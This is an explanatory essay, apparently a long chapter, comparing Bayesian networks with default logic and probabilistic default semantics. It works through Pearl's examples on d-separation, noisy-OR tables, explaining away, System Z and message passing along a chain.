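A full joint distribution over 20 yes-or-no variables needs 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 numbers. If the variables form a chain, with each depending directly only on the one before it, the first needs one number and each of the other 19 needs two, for a total of 39. Most networks are denser than a chain. But if no variable has more than three parents, each needs at most eight numbers, so Harman's 300 propositions need at most 2,400 instead of 10^90. The total grows in proportion to the number of variables, and exponentially only in the number of parents.

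This answers the storage objection for any domain with a sparse graph. If every variable is linked directly to every other, the 20 tables again hold 1,048,575 numbers in total.

McCarthy and Hayes's other objection was that people do not have the required probabilities. The network needs far fewer of them, and Pearl argued that people can supply the ones it needs. A doctor can quickly say how likely a patient with a given disease is to develop a certain complication, but will hesitate over the likelihood of a long combination of findings. People who are reluctant to put a number on an influence can usually still say whether the influence exists. Pearl also thought that people judge probabilities more reliably from cause to effect. For example, if a fingerprint belongs to a certain suspect, the chance of a given laboratory reading depends on the laboratory's procedure. The chance that the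 suspect left the print, given the reading, also depends on how common such prints are.

The network also doesn't need a list of everything that could go wrong with a telephone call. "The call goes through" can have the single parent "dialled the listed number", with a probability of, say, 0.95 if the number was dialled. The remaining 0.05 covers a torn page in the phone book, an out-of-order phone system and everything nobody thought of. The torn page needs its own probability only if someone makes it a variable.

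Someone still has to supply the 0.95. Pearl's points are observations about how people seem to think, and they weaken the objection but don't remove it. Henrion's pathologist usually began with a phrase such as "unlikely" or "a toss-up" and then picked an approximate number, generally from a list of 13.

### Reading independences off the graph

Step 3 declares one independence for each variable, and these imply others that nobody wrote down. Pearl's test for finding them is d-separation (the d stands for "directional"). It looks at every path between two variables, where a path may run along arrows in either direction. Three consecutive variables on a path can form one of three patterns:

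- In a chain, such as rain → wet → slippery, rain affects slipperiness only through wetness. Once we know whether the pavement is wet, rain tells us nothing more about whether it is slippery.
- In a fork, such as rain ← season → sprinkler, the two outer variables share a cause. Each is a clue to the other until we know the season, just as a bird's diet was a clue to whether it flies until we knew the species.
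- In a collider, such as rain → wet ← sprinkler, the two outer variables share an effect, and everything is reversed. The path is closed at first. Learning that the pavement is wet opens it, because evidence for one cause then weakens the case for the other (explaining away). Learning that the pavement is slippery also opens it, since that is a sign that it is wet.

A set Z of known variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z. Z also blocks the path if the path contains a collider and Z contains neither the collider's middle variable nor any of that variable's descendants, the variables reachable from it by following arrows forwards. Z d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them.

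| Pair | Known | State of the paths | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, sprinkler | Nothing | The fork at season is open | Not guaranteed |
| Rain, sprinkler | Season | The fork is blocked and the collider at wet is closed | Yes |
| Rain, sprinkler | Season, slippery | The fork is blocked but the collider is open | Not guaranteed |
| Season, slippery | Wet | Both paths run through a chain at wet | Yes |
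| Season, wet | Rain | The path through the sprinkler is open | Not guaranteed |

Verma and Pearl (1988) proved in *Causal Networks* that any independence shown by d-separation holds whatever numbers are in the tables. Geiger and Pearl (1988) proved the converse in *On the Logic of Causal Models*, that if d-separation does not show an independence, some distribution that fits the graph violates it. So no valid test could find more independences from the graph alone. The test is also fast. Geiger, Verma and Pearl (1989), in *d-Separation*, give an algorithm that finds everything independent of a given variable in time proportional to the number of arrows. *Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026) defined separation by considering all possible functions on a causal graph, and proved that this definition is equivalent to d-separation.

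Two variables may be independent even when the graph does not guarantee it. The numbers in the tables can make them independent, and sometimes no single graph can show every independence. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin and a bell rings if the coins match. The bell is independent of either coin alone, and the coins are independent of each other, but any two of the three determine the third. A graph with arrows from both coins to the bell shows that the coins are independent but not that the bell is independent of each coin. Redrawing the arrows only changes which independences are missing. Geiger and Pearl note that many distributions have this problem, and they accept graphs that omit some independences as long as every independence shown is real.

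### Tables with many parents

A variable's probability table doubles in size with each additional yes-or-no parent. In a network version of the default rule about employed adults, "employed" could have "student" and "dropout" as parents, and its table would have four rows. Adding "retired" would make it eight, including one for retired students who once dropped out. The network would then need four more numbers, whereas Reiter and Criscuolo's default rule needed only one more exception.

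The usual way to keep such tables small is the noisy-OR, for an effect that any of several causes can produce. Each cause i has a probability p_i of producing the effect when it is the only one present. The effect is absent only if every cause that is present fails to produce it, so

P(effect | causes present) = 1 − product of (1 − p_i) over the causes present

With ten possible causes, the full table has 1,024 rows, while the noisy-OR needs ten numbers. Heckerman's *Causal Independence for Knowledge Acquisition and Inference* (1993) calls the noisy-OR the most commonly used model of its kind and traces it to work by the statistician I. J. Good in 1961.

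Henrion adds a base rate p0, the probability that the effect occurs when none of the listed causes is present. In the apple network, late pruning, late fertilizing and a warm fall can each cause a tree to keep growing late in the season. The pathologist put the probability of late growth at 0.1 with none of these, 0.6 with a warm fall alone and 0.8 with late pruning alone. The 0.6 and 0.8 already include the base rate, so the formula has to divide it out:

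1 − 0.9 × (0.4 / 0.9) × (0.2 / 0.9) ≈ 0.91

The pathologist had separately judged the probability with both causes present to be 0.9. The full table has eight entries and the noisy-OR needs only four of them, yet Henrion found the two versions almost identical for most purposes. For one symptom whose causes have several levels of severity, an extended noisy-OR reduced the numbers required from 18 to 5 and differed from the pathologist's own figures by at most 0.15. These comparisons show that the noisy-OR can work, but they involve only one expert and a few tables, which is too little evidence to tell how often it does.

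The noisy-OR has an independence assumption of its own, which is that whether one cause fails to take effect is independent of whether another fails. The causes themselves can be related. For example, a grower who prunes late may well fertilize late too. Srinivas (1993), in *A Generalization of the Noisy-Or Model*, describes an electrical OR gate, which switches on if any of its input lines is on, and supposes that each line can fail with some probability, independently of the others.

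Some causes do interact. Two household cleaners may each be harmless alone but give off a poisonous gas when mixed. Both values of p_i are then 0, so the noisy-OR wrongly gives a probability of 0 for poisoning when someone mixes them. The graph does not show this error, because the assumption that causes do not interact is in the table. Drawing each input line as a variable would show the assumption as a missing arrow between two lines.

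### What a missing arrow claims

An arrow from rain to wet allows wetness to depend on rain, by any amount or none. A missing arrow is a definite claim that one variable does not directly affect the other, and people can dispute it. Five variables make ten pairs, and the pavement graph has arrows for five of them, so it could be wrong about the other five. Someone might object that fallen leaves make a dry pavement slippery in autumn, so there should be an arrow from season to slippery, or that the owner turns the sprinkler off when it rains, so there should be one from rain to sprinkler.

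In the apple network, the expert himself, a pathologist, raised an objection of this kind. The first graph had arrows from the record of cold winter weather to cold stress in the orchard and to reports of cold stress in the region, with no arrow between the last two. This implied that reports from other growers were no evidence about this orchard to anyone who knew the weather record. The pathologist decided on reflection that this was wrong. Further discussion showed that he had been thinking of another variable, the actual presence of cold stress in the region, which nobody could observe directly. With this variable added between the weather record and the other two, he judged cold stress in the orchard and the reports to be independent given the new variable. Henrion, following Pearl, advises that when an independence assumption fails, there is often a hidden cause, and that naming it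 makes the probabilities easier to judge.

Data can also test these claims. To check that the season affects slipperiness only through wetness, one could record the state of the pavement for a year, keep only the wet days and see whether the proportion that are slippery differs between seasons. Such data cannot always settle which way an arrow points. The chains A → B → C and A ← B ← C and the fork A ← B → C all represent the same assumption, that A and C are independent given B. Pearl's survey gives the general rule that two graphs can represent the same distributions if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders (A → B ← C) in which A and C are not connected.

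The network's independence claims also don't depend on the numbers in its tables. Even with careless numbers in the pavement tables, the season remains irrelevant to slipperiness in the network once we know the pavement is wet. Someone writing a default theory has no such list of claims to check, because a conflict like the one between the Quaker rule and the Republican rule isn't visible in either rule alone.

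### What the basic form leaves out

Whoever builds a network has to choose all its variables in advance. The bird rule already covers Polly, but a network about Tweety contains no variable for her. Someone has to copy the network for Polly and, if the two birds could affect each other, decide which arrows connect the copies. The base rate in a noisy-OR allows for unlisted causes but cannot identify them. If an unlisted fungus attacks the apple trees, the program can at best conclude that something other than the listed causes is responsible.

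A basic Bayesian network also has no "all" or "some", so it cannot state Reiter and Criscuolo's rule about American adults and their cars. It can only have a variable for whether Maureen owns a car, or one for each car she might own. This makes it closer to propositional logic than to first-order logic, so it lacks the generality that made default rules compact.

Wrongly leaving out an arrow may do more harm than either limit, because the program will draw a precise conclusion from the omission. In an example of Pearl's, any of three murder suspects could have left the fingerprints on the weapon. Before any test, the suspects' probabilities of having left them are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A laboratory reports how well the print matches each suspect, with likelihoods of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. Multiplying each probability by its likelihood gives 0.48, 0.18 and 0.05, and rescaling these to add up to 1 gives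 the first suspect a probability of about 0.68.

Pearl then multiplies by the likelihoods from a second report, from an independent laboratory. Suppose instead that ten reports arrive with the same figures, but nine of them copy the first. If the network has no arrows between the ten reports, the program multiplies by the same likelihoods ten times and gives the first suspect a probability of 0.97, even though the nine copies add no evidence. The correct graph has a variable for the original examination, with arrows to all ten reports, and gives 0.68.

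The machine with 100 parts is a similar case. A network with 100 variables and no arrows gives the right probability that all the parts work, 0.37, but only because the parts in the example are independent. If they all fail together when the power surges, the probability that they all work is 0.99. If at most one part can be broken at a time, it is 0. Each part works with probability 0.99 in all three cases, so the answers differ only because of how the graph represents the relationships between the parts.

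Conflicting default rules often produce several extensions, which are at least a sign that something needs attention. A network that wrongly omits an arrow gives no such sign, because it still has a single, consistent joint distribution. An unnecessary arrow is much less dangerous, since it only adds numbers to a table, and the conclusions do not change if those numbers do not vary with the added parent. An author in doubt should therefore usually draw the arrow, even though it means more numbers to find and more computation.

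### From path diagrams to the 1988 book

Scientists drew arrows from causes to effects long before AI researchers did. The geneticist Sewall Wright did so in 1921, and economists, sociologists and psychologists later adopted his method, path analysis. Good's 1961 graphs showed yes-or-no causes, any of which could produce an effect. *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) dates the invention of influence diagrams, which also include decisions, to the mid-1970s. According to Henrion, decision analysts typically used them for models with fewer than eight variables.

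In Pearl's account, all these graphs mainly described a probability function, and the calculations were then done with formulas. His note *Influence Diagrams* (2005) argues that influence diagrams had only a mild effect on automated reasoning because they initially lacked a formal basis for modular tables, systematic construction, explicit independences and efficient inference. This is the view of the rival formalism's inventor, but his own papers did supply these tools in the years after influence diagrams appeared.

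In *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines*, Pearl (1982) attacked what he called the "myth" that a workable program for uncertain reasoning had to distort or ignore some laws of probability. The paper covers only trees, in which each variable has at most one parent. Its independence assumption comes from the design of the computation, where each variable has a processor that exchanges messages only with its neighbors. Information from elsewhere above a variable can reach it only through its parent, so the variable must be independent of that information given the parent's value. A year later, Kim and Pearl allowed several parents, provided no two variables had more than one path between them.

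*Bayesian Networks* (Pearl, 1985) defined the formalism for graphs with loops, such as the pavement example. The arrows now stood for direct causal influences, and the paper included the special rule for colliders. The 1986 paper added the construction from an ordered list of variables. It also allowed non-causal arrows, because the factorisation is valid in any order. Pearl's book followed in 1988.

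## Withdrawing conclusions and ignoring irrelevant facts

When we learn a new fact about a bird, we should withdraw the conclusions it undermines and keep the others. Default logic and Bayesian networks both handle simple cases correctly, such as learning that Tweety is a penguin. They differ when one conclusion leads to another, or when the new fact is about a property that nobody considered when writing down the knowledge.

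### A sprinkler is no sign of rain

"If the sprinkler was on, the grass is wet" and "if the grass is wet, it rained" are both reasonable defaults. In default logic they are the normal rules

sprinkler : wet / wet

wet : rain / rain

Suppose a program is given only the fact that the sprinkler was on last night. The first rule adds "the grass is wet", the second adds "it rained", and no fact contradicts either. The single extension therefore contains "it rained", a conclusion derived from the sprinkler being on.

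Pearl (1987), in *Embracing Causality in Default Reasoning*, traced such mistakes to how a program comes to hold a belief. Wet grass that somebody has seen needs an explanation, and rain is a likely one. Here the program only predicted the wet grass, from something that would explain it. Default logic does not distinguish observed facts from predicted ones.

Pearl had two objections to the obvious repair, which is to add the exception "unless the sprinkler was on" to the second rule. He illustrated them with a boy called Joe. Suppose a program assumes by default that a child who can read is over seven. It learns that Joe's father is a professor of English, which suggests that Joe can read. It should not conclude that Joe is over seven, because a professor's son may well read early. First, if we add "unless the father is a professor of English" to the rule, we will also have to add every other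 circumstance that helps children to read early. Second, if a test shows that Joe reads as well as a ten-year-old, that is good evidence that he is over seven, whatever his father's job, but the exception would stop the program from using it.

### Causal and evidential rules

Pearl's own repair labels each rule. A causal rule runs from a cause to its effect, as from sprinkler to wet grass, and an evidential rule runs from an effect to a possible cause, as from wet grass to rain. The program labels its beliefs too. A belief is evidential if the program was given it as a fact or reached it from such facts by evidential rules alone. If every route to it ends in a causal rule, the belief is causal, which means that the program merely expects it. The labels determine which rules the program may use:

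| Belief that meets the rule's condition | Causal rule | Evidential rule |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Gives a causal belief | Gives an evidential belief |
| Causal | Gives a causal belief | May not be used |

If the sprinkler is on, the program forms a causal belief that the grass is wet. It may then predict wet shoes, but it may not infer rain. If the input is instead that the grass is cold and shiny, an evidential rule produces an evidential belief that the grass is wet, and the program may then infer rain. The labels also make it safe to keep both "rain, so wet grass" and "wet grass, so rain" in the same knowledge base, because applying the two rules repeatedly never turns an expectation into evidence.

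A simpler way to avoid the problem is to have no causal rules at all. According to Pearl, the medical program MYCIN did this by using only rules that led from evidence to hypotheses. But a program that makes plans needs causal rules to make predictions. For example, when choosing between a book and a video game for Joe's birthday, it should take into account that the son of an English professor can probably read.

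The labels stop the program from inferring rain from the sprinkler alone, but they fail if somebody also sees that the grass is wet. Because the wet grass is now an observation, the program may use the evidential rule, and it infers rain even though it knows that the sprinkler was on. Pearl considered a further principle, that a known cause of an effect should block every evidential rule that starts from that effect. He applied it to the rule "if the car does not start, the battery is probably dead". Anyone who learns that the starter has burned out, the spark plugs are missing or the tank is empty stops suspecting the battery. People recognise each of these conditions as a cause of the car's not starting when it comes up, rather than storing them all with the rule. Someone's testimony that the car won't start also makes one believe that it won't, but the testimony is an effect of the trouble,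 so one still suspects the battery.

Pearl saw that this principle goes too far. Joe's father is a cause of Joe's reading, so he would again block the inference from the reading test to Joe's age. Missing spark plugs guarantee that a car won't start, but old ones only make that more likely, so only missing plugs should remove the reason to blame the battery. The program therefore needs information about how strongly a cause predicts its effect, which the labels do not include. Pearl thought that a rough grading of rules might be enough, and recommended Bayesian analysis as the standard for designing one.

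### Explaining away

In a network, "rain" and "sprinkler" each have an arrow to "wet", with no arrow between them. Suppose that it rains on 20 per cent of nights, that the sprinkler is on for 30 per cent, and that the grass is wet if and only if at least one of them occurred. Since rain and the sprinkler are independent, their probabilities multiply:

| | Sprinkler on | Sprinkler off |
|---|---|---|
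| Rain | 0.06 (wet) | 0.14 (wet) |
| No rain | 0.24 (wet) | 0.56 (dry) |

The three wet cells add up to 0.44. When the program learns that the grass is wet, the probability of rain rises from 0.20 to

P(rain | wet) = (0.06 + 0.14) / 0.44 ≈ 0.45

If it then learns that the sprinkler was on, only the left-hand column remains, and the probability falls back:

P(rain | wet, sprinkler) = 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.24) = 0.20

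This fall in the probability of rain is called explaining away. The program computes it from the same table that makes wet grass a sign of rain, so it needs no separate rule for withdrawing the inference to rain when the sprinkler is on.

The program also avoids the faulty chain from sprinkler to wet grass to rain. Given only that the sprinkler was on, the grass is certainly wet, but the probability of rain is 0.06/0.30 = 0.20, the same as before. Multiplying along the chain would give 1 × 0.45 = 0.45, which is wrong because 0.45 is an average over all wet nights, including those when the sprinkler was off and rain was the only possible cause.

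The probability of rain returns to exactly 0.20 because the sprinkler never fails to wet the grass. If each cause instead wets the grass nine times out of ten, as in a noisy-OR model, the probability of rain rises to about 0.46 when we see wet grass and falls to about 0.22 when we learn that the sprinkler was on. The wet grass is still slight evidence of rain because the sprinkler might have failed to wet it.

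The difference between missing and old spark plugs also needs no special treatment. Suppose a tenth of cars have a dead battery, which always prevents a start, and other faults stop 2 per cent of the remaining cars. A car that won't start has a dead battery with probability 0.1/0.118, or about 0.85. If its spark plugs are missing, that probability is only 0.10, the same as for any car. If the plugs are old, and old plugs raise the failure rate among cars with good batteries to 10 per cent, the probability is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. As Pearl wanted, missing plugs remove the reason to suspect the battery, while old plugs still leave a dead battery likely.

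Pearl also compared two reports. Joe seemed unable to stand, so the speaker believed he was injured. Harry seemed injured, so the speaker believed he would be unable to stand. A whiskey bottle nearby makes it less likely that Joe is injured, because drunkenness could explain what the speaker saw. It doesn't affect the belief that Harry is injured, because the speaker only predicted that he would be unable to stand. Both reports involve the same two properties, but a network distinguishes them by which property was observed.

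### "Birds fly" as a probability close to 1

Default rules might get some of these benefits if they had a probabilistic meaning. The philosopher Ernest Adams had developed a suitable logic by 1975, and Pearl (1989), in *Probabilistic Semantics for Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, surveyed the approach for AI researchers. "Birds fly" becomes

P(flies | bird) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε (epsilon) is a small number. Nobody has to say how small. A conclusion follows from a set of rules if its probability gets as close to 1 as we like when we make ε small enough, in every distribution that satisfies the rules.

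Suppose that penguins are birds and that penguins do not fly, each with probability at least 1 − ε, alongside the rule about birds. Among penguins, at most a fraction ε are not birds and at most a fraction ε fly. So at least 1 − 2ε of them are flightless birds:

P(bird and does not fly | penguin) ≥ 1 − 2ε

If we now leave out the penguins that are not birds, the proportion of flightless birds among those that remain can only go up. Therefore

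P(does not fly | penguin, bird) ≥ 1 − 2ε

With ε at 0.01, at least 98 per cent of penguins that are birds do not fly. The derivation does not use the rule about birds. That rule describes birds in general and allows a small group of them to behave in any way, so nobody has to rank the penguin rule above it. Poole had to add such a ranking for emus.

The rule about birds implies that penguins are a small share of birds. At most ε of all birds do not fly, and that share includes flightless penguins, so P(penguin | bird) × (1 − 2ε) ≤ ε. With ε at 0.01, penguins are at most about 1 per cent of birds. The program can therefore conclude that a typical bird is not a penguin without being given that as a rule.

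The reading also allows a program to combine conclusions. If two conclusions each have probability at least 1 − ε, both are true with probability at least 1 − 2ε, which also approaches 1 as ε shrinks. With a fixed ε, however, the guarantee weakens with each added conclusion. For the machine with 100 parts, the guaranteed minimum probability is 1 − 100 × 0.01 = 0. Goldszmidt and Pearl (1996), in *Qualitative probabilities for default reasoning, belief revision, and causal modeling*, consider this limitation acceptable because chains of everyday reasoning are short.

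The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more basic objection. The probability that an arbitrary bird can fly is nowhere near 1, and in the zoo it was 0.81. The encyclopedia compares the assumption that it is close to 1 to frictionless planes in physics. Such an idealisation may be useful, but its use here still needs explaining.

### Why red birds are a problem

The extreme-probability reading does not let a program ignore facts that ought not to matter. Suppose that in a different group of a thousand birds, ten are red and cannot fly, while the other 990 are not red and can. Then P(flies | bird) = 0.99, so "birds fly" holds with ε = 0.01, but P(flies | red bird) = 0. A smaller ε does not help, because we can always make the red birds rarer. The rule about birds therefore does not imply that red birds fly, and a program that follows Adams's logic will stop predicting that Tweety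 flies when it is told that Tweety is red.

The program also cannot combine "birds fly" with "animals that fly are airborne" to conclude that birds are airborne, because birds might be a small minority of the animals that fly and might include all the exceptions to the second rule. Goldszmidt and Pearl describe this strategy as extremely cautious, since the program draws a conclusion only if no consistent addition to its rules could overturn it. "Red birds do not fly" would be a consistent addition, so the program cannot conclude from "birds fly" that red birds fly. Pearl therefore proposed Adams's logic as a conservative core, a set of safe conclusions that every nonmonotonic system ought to draw and could add to.

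Default logic treats a property as irrelevant to a conclusion if no rule or fact connects the two. Nothing connects redness with flying, so the bird rule still applies and default logic concludes that Tweety flies. This is wrong for the ten red birds in the example, and default logic cannot detect the error.

### Two general preferences

System Z, which Pearl published in 1990, adds a preference to Adams's logic: treat every situation as being as normal as the rules allow. It first sorts the rules by how exceptional their subjects are:

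1. Look for a situation in which a rule's condition and conclusion are both true and no rule is broken. Give every rule that passes this test priority 0.
2. Remove those rules and repeat the test on the remainder, giving the rules that now pass priority 1.
3. Continue in the same way until no rules are left. If at some stage none of the remaining rules passes, the rules are inconsistent.

A situation that breaks no rule has rank 0. Any other situation has a rank one higher than the priority of the most important rule it breaks. The rank measures how surprising the situation is, and each step up corresponds to multiplying a probability by ε. The program compares the situations consistent with the evidence, and it draws a conclusion if the lowest rank among those where the conclusion is true is lower than the lowest rank among those where it is false.

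Goldszmidt and Pearl apply this to five rules: birds fly, penguins are birds, penguins do not fly, birds have wings, and animals that fly are airborne. An ordinary flying bird with wings breaks none of them, so the rules about birds and about fliers get priority 0. No penguin can satisfy all five, so the two penguin rules get priority 1. These priorities follow from the rules, so no person has to assign them. A red bird that flies has rank 0 and one that does not has rank 1, so we conclude that red birds fly. A flightless penguin breaks only the bird rule and has rank 1, while a flying penguin breaks a penguin rule and has rank 2, so we conclude that penguins do not fly.

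System Z cannot conclude that penguins have wings. A flightless penguin already has rank 1. If it also has no wings, it breaks a second rule of priority 0, but only the highest-priority broken rule counts, so the rank is still 1. Because penguins are exceptional in one respect, they lose every other default about birds. Researchers call this the drowning problem.

Maximum entropy is a different general preference, under which the program chooses the distribution that satisfies the rules and adds the least further information. Suppose the only rule is that 99 per cent of birds fly, and the program has to guess how redness is distributed. The distribution with the most entropy divides both the birds that fly and those that do not evenly between red and other colors. In a thousand birds, that gives 495 red and 495 other birds that fly, and 5 of each that do not, so P(flies | red bird) is still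 0.99. The actual thousand birds have an entropy of about 0.08 bits and the even split about 1.08. The program has no information about which is right, and it chooses the even split, which makes no connection between color and flight.

For defaults, maximum entropy takes the probabilities of the rules towards 1 and, in effect, ranks each situation by the total weight of the rules it breaks. A wingless penguin is then more surprising than a winged one, which avoids the drowning problem. The table compares the methods on the same five rules. The results for Adams's logic and System Z are from Goldszmidt and Pearl, and the others follow from the definitions. For default logic, all five rules are normal defaults.

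| Question | Adams's logic | System Z | Maximum entropy | Default logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do penguins that are birds fly? | No | No | No | Two extensions |
| Are birds typically penguins? | No | No | No | Undecided |
| Do red birds fly? | Undecided | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Are birds airborne? | Undecided | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do penguins have wings? | Undecided | Undecided | Yes | Yes |

Maximum entropy gives the most complete set of answers, but these can depend on how the rules are worded. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has two rules, that Swedes are normally fair and that Swedes are normally tall. If Jon is a short Swede, it still follows under maximum entropy that he is fair. That conclusion no longer follows if the two rules are replaced with the logically equivalent "Swedes are normally tall and fair".

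A program also probably should not always keep the remaining defaults. Suppose birds normally have strong forelimb muscles, and Tweety is a bird that does not fly. The encyclopedia suggests withholding judgement about Tweety's muscles, because weak ones may be why Tweety does not fly. It also reports a growing consensus that the drowning problem should not be "solved". The rules about wings and muscles have the same form, so distinguishing between them requires knowledge about birds that the rules do not contain.

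### Two chains of the same form

The difficulty is clearest if we return to the sprinkler. Compare these pairs of rules:

- Birds fly, and animals that fly are airborne.
- If the sprinkler was on, the grass is wet, and if the grass is wet, it rained.

Both pairs have the form "if A then B, and if B then C", but we want to conclude C from A only in the first. A method that uses only the form of the rules must treat both pairs alike, so it will get one of them wrong. Adams's logic leaves both conclusions undecided. Default logic draws both, and so does System Z, because the rules in each pair don't conflict and any situation with A but without C breaks one of them.

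Maximum entropy gets the sprinkler example wrong. Suppose that it rains on 20 per cent of nights, that the sprinkler is independently on for 1 per cent, and that, as before, the grass is wet if and only if at least one of them occurred. Both rules are now highly reliable, because P(wet | sprinkler) is 1 and P(rain | wet) is 0.2/0.208, or about 0.96. Given only these two figures, maximum entropy treats rain and the sprinkler as independent once we know the grass is wet, so it puts P(rain | sprinkler) at about 0.96. The true value is 0.20, because rain and the sprinkler are actually independent until we learn that the grass is wet, and dependent afterwards. We could correct the error by adding their initial independence as a constraint, but we would have to declare it ourselves.

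Similar trouble arises when every rule runs from cause to effect. Goldszmidt and Pearl consider two rules about a car. If the key is turned, the car starts, and if the key is turned and the battery is dead, it does not. By the same argument that made penguins rare among birds, dead batteries must be rare when the key is turned, but the rules imply nothing about how rare they are otherwise. A program using any of the methods they had discussed up to that point therefore concludes that the battery is fine when the key is turned, but does not draw that conclusion when the key is off. Pearl (2002), in *Reasoning with Cause and Effect*, gives a related case in which a program is asked what happens if we open the left of two locks. It answers that the right lock might get closed, which follows from the constraints it was given but is implausible for real locks.

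Goldszmidt and Pearl solve this by imposing the independence assumptions of a Bayesian network on the ranks. They draw an arrow from each proposition in a rule's condition to the one in its conclusion. They then require a situation's rank to be the sum of how surprising each proposition's value is given its parents' values. This is how a Bayesian network factorises a probability, but with addition in place of multiplication. Since no arrow connects the key and the battery, turning the key no longer affects the program's beliefs about the battery.

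The same requirement also handles a problem similar to the Yale shooting problem. Suppose we add that leaving the headlights on for 12 hours drains the battery. If somebody does this and then turns the key, the car should not start, but the earlier methods allow for the battery surviving and the car starting. With the graph, a surviving battery counts as a surprise, but a car failing to start on a dead battery does not, so the program correctly concludes that the car will not start.

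With this fix, there may no longer be a single best ranking. The two rules "if a then c" and "if b then not c" have two minimal rankings that fit the graph, somewhat as Nixon's two rules had two extensions. Goldszmidt and Pearl get a unique minimal ranking only for certain sets of rules, or if someone supplies a rank for every value of each proposition given its parents, much as in a probability table.

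### Presumed and declared independence

The builder of a Bayesian network declares whether redness is relevant to flying. If "red" is a variable and there is no path between it and "flies", then P(flies | red) = P(flies), so the program ignores color. If the builder knows about the ten red birds, they draw an arrow and fill in a row of zeros for those birds. Such explicit declarations can seem like the decisive advantage of networks over default rules.

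The sprinkler example supports this claim better than the red birds do. Default logic, System Z and maximum entropy all ignore redness without anyone declaring it irrelevant. The two chains need a declaration, or at least some further information, because their rules have the same form but the right answer depends on causal direction. Pearl's labels for causal and evidential rules supply part of that information, and a graph supplies more. The advantage is therefore being able to state which of several possible independences holds when a general presumption would give the wrong one.

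A logic can make such statements too. *On the Logic of Defaults* (Geffner, 1988) presented a system of six rules based on probability theory and notions of relevance. *Probabilistic Semantics and Defaults* (Neufeld and Poole) proposed a graph without numbers that records conditional independences and which facts make which others more probable. It needs the independences because one fact can make a second more probable, and the second a third, without the first making the third more probable. In the first sprinkler example, the sprinkler raises the probability of wet grass from 0.44 to 1, and wet grass raises that of rain from 0.20 to 0.45, but the sprinkler does not change the probability of rain. *Causal Default Reasoning* (Geffner, 1994) drew mainly on ideas from Bayesian networks to explain which conclusions people prefer when defaults are causal. None of this work required probability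 tables, so independence can be declared without the rest of the network formalism.

There is also a good case for leaving irrelevance implicit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people constantly meet new factors and combinations of factors and cannot check in advance that each is irrelevant, so they have to presume it is unless they know otherwise. Tweety may be red, may have hatched on a Tuesday and may live near a railway line. A program that needed an explicit statement that each such fact is irrelevant would never predict that anything flies.

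Network builders rely on the same presumption. A network about Tweety usually has no variable for the day of hatching, so the program, like a default theory, ignores the day because nobody mentioned it. Even among the listed variables, builders declare much of the irrelevance by leaving out arrows. A network of 300 variables has 44,850 pairs, and if no variable has more than three parents, at least 43,956 of those pairs have no arrow. Nobody considers that many pairs one at a time. The builder names a few direct influences on each variable and assumes the list is complete. This resembles Reiter's closed-world default. Goldszmidt and Pearl make the assumption openly, since their graph is correct only if the rules mention every causal influence among the events of interest.

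The two approaches still differ after color has been left out. A count of red birds would at once refute the network's missing arrow from "red" to "flies". In a default theory, the assumption that color is irrelevant is unwritten and may hold only until another rule interferes. If somebody later adds "red birds do not fly" as a normal default, the old bird rule still applies to red birds, and the theory has two extensions. System Z handles the addition better. It gives the new rule priority 1, so it concludes that red birds do not fly, without any change to the old rule. In the network, somebody has to add the arrow and replace the old table with one that has a row for each color.

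## Computing the answer

A network of 20 yes-or-no variables in a chain stores only 39 numbers, but a program can still take far too long to answer a question with it. Computing the probability of the last variable from the joint distribution means adding up half of the 1,048,576 entries, each a product of 20 factors. In his 1986 paper, Pearl treated computing time as a separate problem from storage. Default logic has a similar problem, because the definition of an extension gives a way to check a guess about which rules apply, but with 20 rules there are 2^20 possible guesses.

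### Messages along a chain

The way out for a chain is to do the additions early. For A → B → C,

P(c) = sum over all a and b of P(a) × P(b | a) × P(c | b)

The last factor does not depend on a, so a program can add up P(a) × P(b | a) over the values of A, which gives P(b), and then add up P(b) × P(c | b) over the values of B. It doesn't have to list the combinations of all three variables. Pearl's algorithm organizes this as messages between neighboring variables. Each message is a list with one number for each value of a variable.

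His worked example is a longer version of the case of the three murder suspects and the fingerprints. A stands for the killer, B for the last person to hold the weapon, and C for the laboratory's report on the prints. Given the testimony so far, the suspects have probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 of being the killer. The last person to hold the weapon was the killer with probability 0.8, and each of the other two with probability 0.1.

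The message from A to B is the list (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Combining it with B's table gives the probability that each suspect held the weapon last:

- First suspect: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.66
- Second suspect: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.17
- Third suspect: also 0.17

The laboratory's report has the same likelihoods as before, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. This message travels up the chain from C to B. Multiplying the two lists term by term gives 0.528, 0.102 and 0.085, which add up to 0.715. Dividing each product by this total gives 0.738, 0.143 and 0.119.

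To work out what the report implies about the killer, the program uses B's table in the other direction. If the first suspect is the killer, the likelihood of the report is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.75. For the other two it is 0.61 and 0.54. So B sends A the message (0.75, 0.61, 0.54). The program multiplies this by (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and divides by the total, again 0.715, to get 0.839, 0.085 and 0.076.

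Pearl next supposes that the first suspect produces a strong alibi, evidence ten times less likely if he is the killer than if either of the others is. This multiplies his entry for A by 0.1, and A sends B a new message, (0.08, 0.1, 0.1). Following Pearl's rules through to the end gives these results:

| Evidence so far | First suspect is the killer | First suspect held the weapon last |
|---|---|---|
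| Testimony | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Testimony and laboratory report | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Testimony, report and alibi | 0.34 | 0.38 |

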